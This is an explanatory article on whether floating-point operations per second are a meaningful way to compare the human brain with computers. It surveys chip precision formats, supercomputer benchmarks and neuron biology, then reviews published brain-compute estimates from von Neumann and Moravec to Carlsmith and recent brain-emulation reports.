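# Are FLOP/s a meaningful way to compare brains with computers?

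## Floating-point operations, neurons and the comparison between them

FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) is a unit of computing speed that engineers use to rate supercomputers and AI chips. AI forecasters have also used it, or similar units such as "calculations per second", to rate the human brain. They estimate how much calculation the brain's activity amounts to and compare the result with the computers of their time. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. Critics reply that brains do no floating-point arithmetic, that their signals are partly analogue and noisy, and that a count of operations does not measure intelligence.

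### What a FLOP is

A floating-point number is a number in scientific notation, with a short string of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers.

Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits has to multiply 321,000 by 0.0456. It stores the numbers as 3.21 × 10⁵ and 4.56 × 10⁻². It multiplies the digits (3.21 × 4.56 = 14.6376) and adds the exponents (5 − 2 = 3). Then it moves the decimal point so that one digit comes before it, which gives 1.46376 × 10⁴, and rounds to three digits. The result is 1.46 × 10⁴, or 14,600, while the exact answer is 14,637.6. Real hardware works in base two and also keeps track of a sign, but it follows the same steps and has the same kind of small rounding error. The size of the error depends on how many digits the format can hold.

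FLOP is a quantity and FLOP/s is a rate. People often confuse the two, partly because news reports write "exaflop" for a rate and chip makers write FLOPS with a capital S. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. A chip running continuously at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would classify the picture in a ten-thousandth of a second and finish the training in 28 hours. The standard prefixes are tera (10¹²), peta (10¹⁵), exa (10¹⁸) and zetta (10²¹).

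### One chip, seven speeds

A FLOP/s figure means little unless the precision is also known. Precision, measured in bits, is how finely the machine distinguishes values. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven and a 16-bit number about three. The usual 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so chips attach a shared scale factor to each small block of numbers to make the format usable.

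Physicists who simulate the weather generally want 64-bit numbers, because rounding errors accumulate over a long calculation. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers. A circuit that multiplies shorter numbers is also far smaller, so a designer can fit many more on a chip. NVIDIA's specification for its Rubin GPU, a current AI processor, shows how much difference this makes.

| Number format | Peak rate of one Rubin GPU (FLOP/s) | Multiple of the 64-bit rate |
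|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, "sparse" | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ | about 1,500 |
| 4-bit, "dense" | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | about 1,060 |
| 8-bit or 6-bit | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | about 530 |
| 16-bit | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | about 120 |
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | about 60 |
| 32-bit | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | about 4 |
| 64-bit | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 1 |

The "sparse" rate assumes that some of the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip. Tom's Hardware points out that NVIDIA uses this rate as its headline figure. A single Rubin chip reaches at least 35 times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 4 bits, but it would take 30 chips to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 64 bits.

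Supercomputers have a different convention. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the fastest machines, is based on 64-bit arithmetic in a test called High Performance Linpack, which solves a very large system of equations. The current leader is LineShine, in Shenzhen, with 2.198 exaFLOP/s. It took first place in June 2026 and kept it in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). NVIDIA rates a data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips at 2 zettaFLOP/s, about 900 times LineShine's result, but that figure is for sparse 4-bit arithmetic. At 64 bits, the same chips have a combined peak of about 1.3 exaFLOP/s, less than LineShine's measured speed.

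A computer's peak rate also differs from the rate it achieves in practice. The peak is the rate it would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy at every tick of the clock. On an actual problem, units are often idle because their numbers have not yet arrived from memory. LineShine has a peak of 2.736 exaFLOP/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), so it achieves about 80 percent of its peak on Linpack. Linpack keeps this idle time low because it reuses each number many times after fetching it. LineShine also has the world's best score on HPCG, a test closer to data-heavy scientific work, but that score is only 0.022 exaFLOP/s, under one percent of its peak.

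The ranking of the machines also changes with the test. Japan's Fugaku has less than half the Linpack rate of the American machine Aurora but nearly three times its HPCG rate. On a test that allows lower precision for part of the work, LineShine drops to fourth, and El Capitan, second on Linpack, leads with a score 9.2 times its 64-bit score. Since FLOP/s does not give a single ranking of supercomputers, it is unlikely to do better when a brain is included. Carlsmith handles the problem by assuming that memory and communication are adequate, and he warns that his figures do not show which actual computers would match a person.

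### How a neuron works

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. Branches called dendrites receive most of the incoming signals. A long fibre, the axon, carries outgoing signals away from the cell body and splits at its far end to reach many other cells. Molecular pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different on the two sides. This difference creates a voltage across the membrane, with the inside of a resting neuron roughly 70 millivolts below the outside.

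Signals from other neurons push this voltage up or down. If it rises to a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage shoots up and falls back within about a millisecond. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to the terminals at its end.

Each terminal meets another cell, usually at a dendrite, at a junction called a synapse, where a very thin gap separates the two cells. When the spike reaches the terminal, it opens another set of channels, which let in calcium. The calcium can cause small sacs to release molecules called neurotransmitters into the gap. These molecules drift across and bind to receptors on the other side. Ion channels there open, and the voltage in that stretch of dendrite rises slightly if the synapse is excitatory or falls slightly if it is inhibitory. The receiving neuron in effect adds up a great many of these small changes, which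 may or may not bring it to its own threshold.

Neuroscientists often summarise the expected effect of a signal across a synapse in one number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the past activity of the two neurons that the synapse connects, and most accounts of learning treat these changes as central. Artificial neural networks use a simplified version of this idea, in which the program multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. This similarity makes it tempting to use synapses to count a brain's multiplications.

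An adult male brain has about 86 billion neurons, give or take 8 billion, and about as many other cells, according to the best available count, which Carlsmith takes from Azevedo and colleagues (2009). Nobody has counted the synapses of a whole human brain, but the usual estimates are 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, or roughly one thousand to ten thousand per neuron. The average firing rate is the least certain of these figures. A busy neuron can fire a hundred or more times a second, but most neurons are quiet most of the time, and estimates of the average across the whole brain tend to lie between about 0.1 and a few spikes per second per neuron.

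This account is simplified. Neurons also release chemicals that spread widely and alter the behaviour of whole groups of cells. Some pass current directly to their neighbours through electrical synapses, and the electric fields around active cells may affect others nearby. Non-neuronal cells called glia, which textbooks long treated as support cells, may also help process information. Researchers haven't settled how much any of this matters to what a brain can do, and Carlsmith's interviews with experts left him struck by how little anyone knows about how the brain processes information. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when he wrote, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. He also cites an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who tried the standard methods of neuroscience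 on a simulated microprocessor, a device engineers understand completely. The methods found interesting patterns but gave no useful description of how the chip processes information.

### Analogue, digital and random

A digital device represents a value by one of a fixed set of separate states, and restores that state at each step. In a logic circuit, a voltage that has dropped slightly still counts as a 1, and the next component outputs a 1 at full strength, so small disturbances die away. An analogue device represents a value by a continuously varying physical quantity. In the mechanical differential analysers that scientists used before electronic computers, the rotation of a shaft represented a number, and a set of gears turned a third shaft by half the sum of the rotations of two others. Any slip in the gears directly changed the answer.

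Both digital and analog processes can be deterministic or stochastic. A deterministic process always gives the same output for the same input, while a stochastic one has outcomes that vary at random. For example, a digital program can draw random numbers, and an analog machine made of perfect gears would be deterministic.

The brain is partly digital and partly analogue. A spike is all-or-nothing. A stimulus that barely reaches the threshold produces much the same spike as a strong one, and the axon's membrane regenerates the spike at full size as it travels, much as a logic circuit restores the voltage of a 1. However, the voltage in a dendrite and the interval between spikes can take any value within a range. Even the spike may not be purely binary, since Carlsmith cites recent evidence that what happens at the synapse can depend on more than whether the neuron fired. Transmission is also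 partly random, in that the same spike at the same synapse releases transmitter only some of the time.

### From von Neumann to the forecasters

The comparison is almost as old as the electronic computer. John von Neumann, the mathematician whose design most computers still follow, compared the neuron with the vacuum tube and the transistor in lectures he prepared for Yale University, published after his death as *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). The artificial parts were 10⁴ to 10⁵ times faster, because a neuron needs around a hundredth of a second before it can fire normally again. The neuron was smaller and used less power, each by a factor of 10⁸ to 10⁹. He divided this advantage by the difference in speed and calculated that nervous tissue performs about 10⁴ times as many elementary actions per second as 1950s machinery of the same volume or power consumption.

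He did not rely heavily on the figure. Some steps in a calculation need the results of others, so many slow parts working in parallel cannot always replace a few fast ones. A single figure of merit is therefore not completely valid. He also doubted that the neuron was the right unit to count. If a neuron responds to particular combinations of synapses, one should presumably count synapses instead, which he estimated would raise the total by a factor of 10 to 100.

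Precision seems to have interested von Neumann most. He had called the nervous system "prima facie digital", but he noticed that nerves signal the strength of a stimulus by how often they fire, usually 50 to 200 times a second in the cases he discussed. Such a code carries two or three decimal digits, while the computers of his day worked with ten or twelve. He wrote that no known machine could work reliably at such low precision. But the code is more robust, because a lost pulse barely alters the message, while a lost digit can make a number meaningless.

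That last point is now out of date, which helps the comparison. Two or three decimal digits are equivalent to between seven and ten bits, and the Rubin chip does much of its computation with fewer. His contrast between parallel brains and serial machines is also weaker now that LineShine runs on nearly fourteen million processor cores. His warning about the single figure of merit still holds, as the HPCG scores show.

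The roboticist Hans Moravec in the 1990s and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2005 used the comparison to predict when an affordable computer would match the brain's computing power. The price of computation had been falling at a fairly steady rate for decades, so if the brain's capacity can be measured on the same scale, one can extend the trend to find the year. Both men knew that the hardware would do nothing without the right software, and both gave separate arguments that the software would come. Moravec held that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

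The simplest objection is that the brain performs no floating-point operations to count. No neuron stores a number as digits and an exponent, no synapse multiplies two such numbers, and no clock divides the brain's activity into steps. Even if someone found a fair way to convert that activity into FLOP/s, a higher figure would not necessarily mean greater intelligence, since a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but is not more intelligent.

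Carlsmith accepts that the brain may not perform anything resembling a FLOP, but denies that this affects his estimates. They require only that a computer with enough FLOP/s could perform the same tasks as the brain. On that reading, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s describes a computer that could replace a brain at those tasks, and the figure rises or falls with how much of the brain's biology the computer has to copy.

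## How spikes and synapses are converted into FLOP/s

Most published figures for the brain come from one multiplication. The estimator takes the number of synapses, multiplies it by the average number of spikes that reach a synapse each second, and multiplies again by the FLOP a computer would need to reproduce what one spike does at one synapse:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per synaptic operation

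A synaptic operation is one spike arriving at one synapse and acting on the receiving neuron. Carlsmith, who wrote the fullest study of the subject, uses the formula with these inputs.

| Input | Low | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | measured in samples and scaled up |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 | inferred from recordings and energy use |
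| FLOP per synaptic operation | 1 | 100 | chosen by the modeller |
| Product (FLOP/s) | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | |

The low and high estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. The synapse count and the firing rate each contribute a factor of 10. The remaining factor of 100 comes from the number of FLOPs per spike at each synapse, which nobody has measured.

### Where the inputs come from

The synapse count is the input closest to a measurement. Synapses are a few hundred nanometres across, so anatomists need an electron microscope to see them, and synapses begin to decay soon after death. Researchers count them in small pieces of tissue and scale the result up to the whole brain, which is why the total is still uncertain by a factor of ten.

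Researchers mostly have to infer the firing rate, because they can record from only a small share of a living brain's neurons at once, and their electrodes tend to pick up busy cells and miss quiet ones. On one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire. Carlsmith therefore gives most weight to estimates based on energy use. Peter Lennie (2003) calculated how many spikes the human cortex has enough energy to produce. He got an average of 0.16 per second per neuron, or 0.94 on assumptions that all tend to understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Many older FLOP/s estimates came out higher in large part because they used 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith thinks 100 is too high but doesn't rule out 10, which would raise the top of his range to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

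The number of FLOP per spike at each synapse depends on the model of the neuron. Suppose a neuron is at −70 millivolts and a spike arrives at a synapse with a weight of 0.2 millivolts. The simplest program adds 0.2 to −70 and stores −69.8, which takes one FLOP. It needs no multiplication, because the spike either arrives or doesn't. Artificial neural networks use two FLOP per connection, a multiplication and an addition, because the number they pass along is more like a firing rate than a single spike. A real neuron needs several spikes to signal a rate, so two FLOP per spike would probably be too many.

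Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP allows for more biological detail. The channels at a synapse open and close over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar assigned 40 FLOP to tracking that response. The other 60 are a safety margin. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough, so his estimate is best compared with a chip's 8-bit speed rather than its much lower 64-bit speed.

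Another weakness of the formula is that it multiplies two averages, which is reliable only if neurons with many synapses fire about as often as neurons with few. More than half of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have comparatively few synapses each, so the average neuron's firing rate may be a poor estimate of how often the average synapse receives a spike.

### Bits, words and operations

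Carlsmith quotes two older estimates that used the same multiplication but counted bits. Robert Freitas (1996) assumed 10¹⁰ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing ten times a second. He counted each arriving spike as one bit, which gave 10¹⁴ bits per second, then divided by 64 because the largest supercomputers worked with 64-bit numbers, which gave about 10¹² FLOP/s. Nick Bostrom (1998) assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and five bits per signal. He counted every bit as an operation and got 10¹⁷ operations per second.

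Before rounding, these results differ by a factor of 160,000. Different assumptions about biology explain a factor of 500, since Bostrom assumes the brain handles 5 × 10¹⁶ signals a second and Freitas assumes only 10¹⁴. The remaining factor of 320 comes from different counting conventions, since Bostrom counts each signal as five operations and Freitas counts it as one sixty-fourth of an operation.

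Counting one FLOP per spike, and stating the precision separately, avoids a problem with each rule. Freitas's division undercounts the operations a computer would need. It assumes a chip can pack 64 separate spikes into one operation, but adding up 64 synaptic weights takes about 64 additions, however short the weights are. Bostrom's rule overcounts operations, because a chip can add two five-bit numbers in a single step.

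Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, give each operation far more bits. In their model a neuron adds up the inputs from all its synapses whenever it fires, so a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses performs about that many FLOP per spike. They calculate the precision of each FLOP from timing:

precision in bits = log₂(membrane time constant ÷ shortest interval the neuron can distinguish)

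The membrane time constant, which describes how quickly a change in voltage fades, is 20 milliseconds in Ma and Guo's model. The result is 34 bits if a neuron can distinguish moments a picosecond apart, and 138 bits if it can distinguish moments separated by the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which they treat as the physical limit on how finely time can be divided. They acknowledge that the true limit for neurons is unknown, but there is no sign that it is near either of these times. In an extreme case that Carlsmith cites, neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. A resolution of ten microseconds would give about 11 bits.

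Ma and Guo estimate that the whole brain performs 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Their estimate is this high mainly because they assume every neuron fires at its maximum rate, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. On Lennie's figures, an average rate less than 1/500 of that would already exceed the brain's energy supply. With Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same formula gives 8.6 × 10¹² to 8.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, almost exactly what the ordinary synapse count gives at one FLOP per spike.

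Ma and Guo also calculate FLOP/s from the brain's storage capacity. They divide it by the 192 bits that a 64-bit operation occupies (two inputs and one output) and by a cycle of 50 milliseconds, and get 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This uses the larger of their two storage estimates, 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes. The smaller one, 8.24 × 10¹⁵ bytes, would have given about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They present their figures as maximums and conclude that the brain should be measured by something other than FLOP/s.

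### What the synapse count leaves out

The estimate also has to include the computation that determines when a neuron fires and the computation involved in learning. Carlsmith adds both to the synapse count and calls the whole approach the mechanistic method, since it estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. To determine how much biological detail the model needs, he looks at the signals between cells. A process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only if it changes the signals that neuron sends to other cells, so a program that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest.

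Simulating neurons' firing can take roughly as much computation as simulating their synapses. Synapses outnumber neurons by a thousand to one or more, but a program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives does so perhaps once a second, while it may have to update each neuron's voltage every millisecond.

The FLOP/s needed to simulate a neuron's firing depend on the model used. A simple rule that adds up the inputs and passes on the total if it is positive needs about 100 FLOP/s per neuron if the program applies it every 10 milliseconds. With 10¹¹ neurons, that makes 10¹³ FLOP/s. A model by Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, needs about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁵ in total. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which uses differential equations to describe the flow of ions through the membrane, needs about 120 FLOP for each tenth of a millisecond,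 or roughly a million FLOP/s per neuron and 10¹⁷ for the brain. Carlsmith expects that many computational neuroscientists would consider this model more detailed than necessary. Deep networks that imitate a single neuron need much more computation, and a later section covers them.

Learning is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain does it. One family of rules strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, which takes perhaps three to five FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains most artificial networks, adds about as many FLOP as running the network takes, and three of the researchers Carlsmith interviewed favoured a similar figure. New connections probably grow too slowly to matter. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines (the small bumps on which many synapses sit) appeared or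 vanished over two weeks. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per synaptic operation for learning, which again gives an upper estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith adds no FLOP/s for glia, electrical synapses, diffusing chemicals or electric fields. Most of these signals are slower than spikes, less precisely aimed or less common. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each one took as much compute to model as a neuron, they would only about double the total. He leaves these mechanisms out mainly because neuroscientists generally treat them as secondary, though he concedes that this view may partly reflect old assumptions and the limits of their instruments.

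After rounding, the total for synapses, firing and learning is still 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The similar ranges for the three parts don't independently support one another. Carlsmith started from one FLOP per synaptic operation and noticed that allowing 10 to 100 times more would cover many other models as well.

The method could easily give too high a figure. Suppose someone who didn't know how chips work applied it to the V100, an older NVIDIA chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. At one FLOP per transistor per tick, they would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip's actual capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times less, because a single multiplication takes many transistors. Counting synapses may overestimate the brain's FLOP/s in a similar way if neurons do their work in groups. There is some evidence that they do, since most of the activity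 in local networks of thousands of neurons seems to vary along only about ten independent dimensions.

The estimate could also be too low, because Carlsmith counts FLOP at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If a program had to update every synapse each millisecond, even one FLOP per update would come to 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures more convincing. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the probability that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. These probabilities are his personal judgement after consulting more than 30 experts. He is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic than average to low figures.

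### Scaling up from the eye

The other main approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, doesn't require counting synapses. The estimator finds a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, works out how much calculation the computer needs, and scales up to the whole brain. Moravec applied this method to the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue in the eye that carries out the first stage of vision.

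About a million nerve fibres carry the retina's output to the brain. Moravec assumed that each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the visual field. In his experience with robot vision, a program needed about 100 calculations to detect either one. He assumed ten detections per second, since people can't distinguish separate images much faster than that. This gave 10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina. By his figures, the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, which he rounded to 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the brain.

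But the retina does more than Moravec allowed for. It anticipates the path of moving objects, responds when an expected flash doesn't appear, adapts to huge changes in brightness and suppresses the blur when the eyes jump. Researchers have since built models to meet a stricter goal, predicting the spikes that retinal cells produce.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network to predict the responses of salamander retinas. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, not far below the retina's own reliability of 0.8. Predicting one second of output takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Most of this computation is in the early layers, which all the cells share, so the FLOP/s per cell depends on how many cells the network covers. It is about 2 × 10⁹ with around ten cells and would be about 10⁷ with 2,500. Carlsmith used 10⁷, which makes 10¹³ FLOP/s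 for the whole retina, but he says he had no clear basis for choosing the number of cells. He calculates about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s from a network that Batty and colleagues (2017) trained on primate retinas. These estimates are 10,000 to 100,000 times higher than Moravec's for the retina.

Scaling up to the brain adds another large uncertainty, as Carlsmith's comparison of different scaling factors shows.

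| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the networks' 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Even the ratio of the brain's weight to the retina's is uncertain by a factor of 20, because Moravec put the retina at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar at 0.4. Moravec defended using mass and volume by arguing that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who has written widely on brain emulation, replied that the tissues are too different to compare by volume and that neuron count is a better basis.

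It isn't clear whether scaling up from the retina overestimates or underestimates the brain's computation. Moravec argued that evolution has perfected the retina because vision is so important, so it probably does more computation for its size than average brain tissue. But the cortex has denser connections, more feedback and probably more capacity to change with experience. Carlsmith treats the neural networks that predict the retina's spikes as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is too low. He suspects that they use many more FLOP than necessary, since no one has shown that a program using fewer couldn't predict the same spikes.

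Image classifiers allow a similar comparison with the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter account of the same research, uses EfficientNet-B2, which needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify an image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match their pace. The visual cortex has roughly 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, and its best-studied part, the primary visual cortex, has 0.3 to 3 percent. Scaling by these shares alone gives between 10¹¹ and about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain.

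That is almost certainly too low, because the visual cortex does far more than classify images. It also takes part in prediction, learning and the control of movement. The classifiers Carlsmith examined were also worse than people at classification. They worked with smaller images and fewer categories, and they failed on altered pictures that people recognise easily. If classification accounts for one percent of what the visual cortex does, and human-level classification would take ten times as much calculation, the estimate rises a thousandfold, to between 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁵. Those two numbers are invented for the example, but any version of the estimate depends on numbers like them, which neuroscientists can't yet provide. Carlsmith concludes only that the visual cortex provides weak evidence against his main range being much too low.

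Estimates based on other parts of the brain are similar. Kurzweil got 10¹⁴ calculations per second from a program that locates the source of a sound, and 10¹⁵ from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum. Eric Drexler (2019) compared the brain with Google's image-recognition and translation networks and with a speech-recognition network, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's functional capacity. These comparisons have the same weakness as the visual-cortex estimate, because they depend on how much of the brain tissue's work the program really does.

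### Levels of detail and time steps

Much higher figures come from research on emulation, which aims to reproduce a brain's internal workings as well as its abilities. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimates the processing power needed at several levels of detail. Both Carlsmith and *Brain performance in FLOPS*, an AI Impacts web page that collects such estimates, give these figures from the report.

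| Level of detail | What the program keeps track of | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue network population model | average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neural network | spikes and the strengths of connections | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | voltages, currents and ion channels within each cell | 10²² |
| Metabolome | concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | the condition of the cell's molecular machinery | 10²⁷ |
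| Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | individual molecules and their random movements | 10⁴³ |

For each level of detail, the calculation multiplies the number of things to track by the FLOP needed to update each one and by the number of updates per second. More detail means more things to track and usually shorter time steps. A spiking model may advance a millisecond at a time, so one second takes 1,000 steps. Simulations of individual atoms typically advance by about a femtosecond, so one second takes 10¹⁵ steps. The shorter time step alone raises the estimate by twelve orders of magnitude, and the number of atoms to track raises it further.

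The estimates are rough even for this subject. Carlsmith points out that the figure of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a spiking network seems inconsistent with the method used for the others. Updating 10¹⁵ synapses 1,000 times a second, at 10 FLOP per update, would take 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

People who cite Sandberg and Bostrom also quote different ranges. Carlsmith gives 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, which leaves out the level of single molecules. AI Impacts gives 10¹² to 10²⁸, but that range covers estimates by various authors, and the group has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015.

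None of these ranges measures what experts consider likely. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants thought emulation would require a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. That range still spans a factor of ten million, and people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample of neuroscientists. One researcher can also give very different figures for different purposes. Henry Markram, who led a large European effort to simulate the brain, estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation and about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s for one that includes molecules.

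Seventeen years after Sandberg and Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the hardware requirements as "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. They worked out two scenarios as reference points. The simpler one uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, which add up their inputs, gradually lose the accumulated voltage and fire at a fixed threshold. Each spike produces a brief synaptic response that rises and fades. In the more complex scenario, each neuron has five compartments with their own Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and synapses become temporarily stronger or weaker with use.

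For a human brain, they find that these scenarios would require a very large cluster of chips, but one within reach of leading AI companies. Their example is xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips had a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The 40,000-chip Rubin data centre described earlier would have a 16-bit peak of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Researchers have already run a simplified model of human-brain scale on 14,000 GPUs. However, Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory and the connections between chips tighter limits than peak speed for models of mammal-sized brains.

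The number of FLOP/s also depends greatly on how the program handles time. In a time-based simulation, the computer updates every neuron and synapse at each step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. In an event-driven simulation, it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If a synapse receives one spike a second, the time-based simulation updates it 10,000 times in that second, while the event-driven one updates it once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven synapses would reduce the total by several orders of magnitude, even in the complex scenario, where the neurons still need updating at every step. This difference also explains much of the gap between Carlsmith's range, which is based on spikes, and Sandberg and Bostrom's 10¹⁸ for a spiking network, which is based on time steps. The saving is smaller in dense networks with high firing rates, because tracking so many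 events also takes computation. Most GPU software doesn't yet support event-driven simulation.

Both scenarios leave out glia, the chemicals that alter the behaviour of groups of neurons, and the lasting changes in synapses that underlie long-term memory. An emulation of either kind could not form new memories. More realistic neurons might need hundreds of compartments rather than five, and the computation required would rise in proportion. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can show which details matter. They recommend starting with roundworms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies, whose nervous systems are small enough for researchers to map the wiring and record the activity of the same animal. Researchers could then test which details a model can leave out.

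## What it could mean for a brain to equal a number of FLOP/s

Published figures for the brain run from about 10¹² FLOP/s to 10⁴³. Part of that spread has nothing to do with biology, because the estimators were answering different questions. A sentence like "the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s" can make any of three claims:

- The brain performs 10¹⁵ floating-point operations every second.
- A computer needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to simulate the brain.
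- 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, with the right software, to do what the brain does.

Long multiplication shows how these differ. Suppose someone takes a minute to multiply 4,738 by 2,916 with pencil and paper. A chip would need one FLOP, so the person's rate is about 0.02 FLOP/s. Counting every single-digit multiplication and addition separately might bring the total to 50 steps, which is still less than one a second. But on Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a computer simulating the person's neurons for that minute would use at least 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and perhaps 10,000 times as many.

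In image recognition, by contrast, the classifier from the last section needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to keep up with a person on a cruder version of the task. But nobody can identify any floating-point multiplications in the person's brain while they recognise pictures.

| | Long multiplication on paper | Recognising ten pictures a second |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s the person performs | about 0.02 | none that anyone can identify |
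| FLOP/s to simulate the person's brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| FLOP/s enough for the task | about 0.02 | about 10¹⁰, for a cruder version |

Carlsmith warns that the spikes and energy a brain uses for a task don't reveal how many FLOP the task requires, and gives mental multiplication as an example. He thinks spotting predators or food is a fairer test of what neurons can do, since the brain was never optimised for multiplying large numbers.

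If a simulated person running on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s behaves like the real one, then 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for that person's tasks. It may not be necessary, because a quite different program might do the same tasks with fewer FLOP/s. *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Open Philanthropy's notes of conversations with a research scientist at Google DeepMind, suggests that many of the brain's neurons may be there to help it find a solution while it is learning. Once the brain has learned the solution, a much smaller program might approximate it. Marblestone also distinguishes the FLOP/s needed to capture everything a brain does, including maintaining itself, from the FLOP/s needed to capture only the part that matters to computation.

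Carlsmith takes "what the brain does" to mean tasks, which he defines by the outputs they require for given inputs. One example is reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it, all within an hour. Another is reviewing a *Nature* submission about as well as an average reviewer would, within a week. He treats whether a machine doing these tasks is conscious as a separate question. If a task also requires a body, he counts only the brain's share of the work.

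### How many bricks equal a steel bridge

Carlsmith compares his project to that of builders who want to put a brick bridge across a river and have only one existing bridge to learn from. If that bridge is brick, they can count the bricks. If it is steel, they can try to work out how many bricks could replace a given amount of steel. Either way, they may become confident that 100,000 bricks is enough, but they won't know the smallest number that would work, because they have studied only one bridge, not the limits of bridge design.

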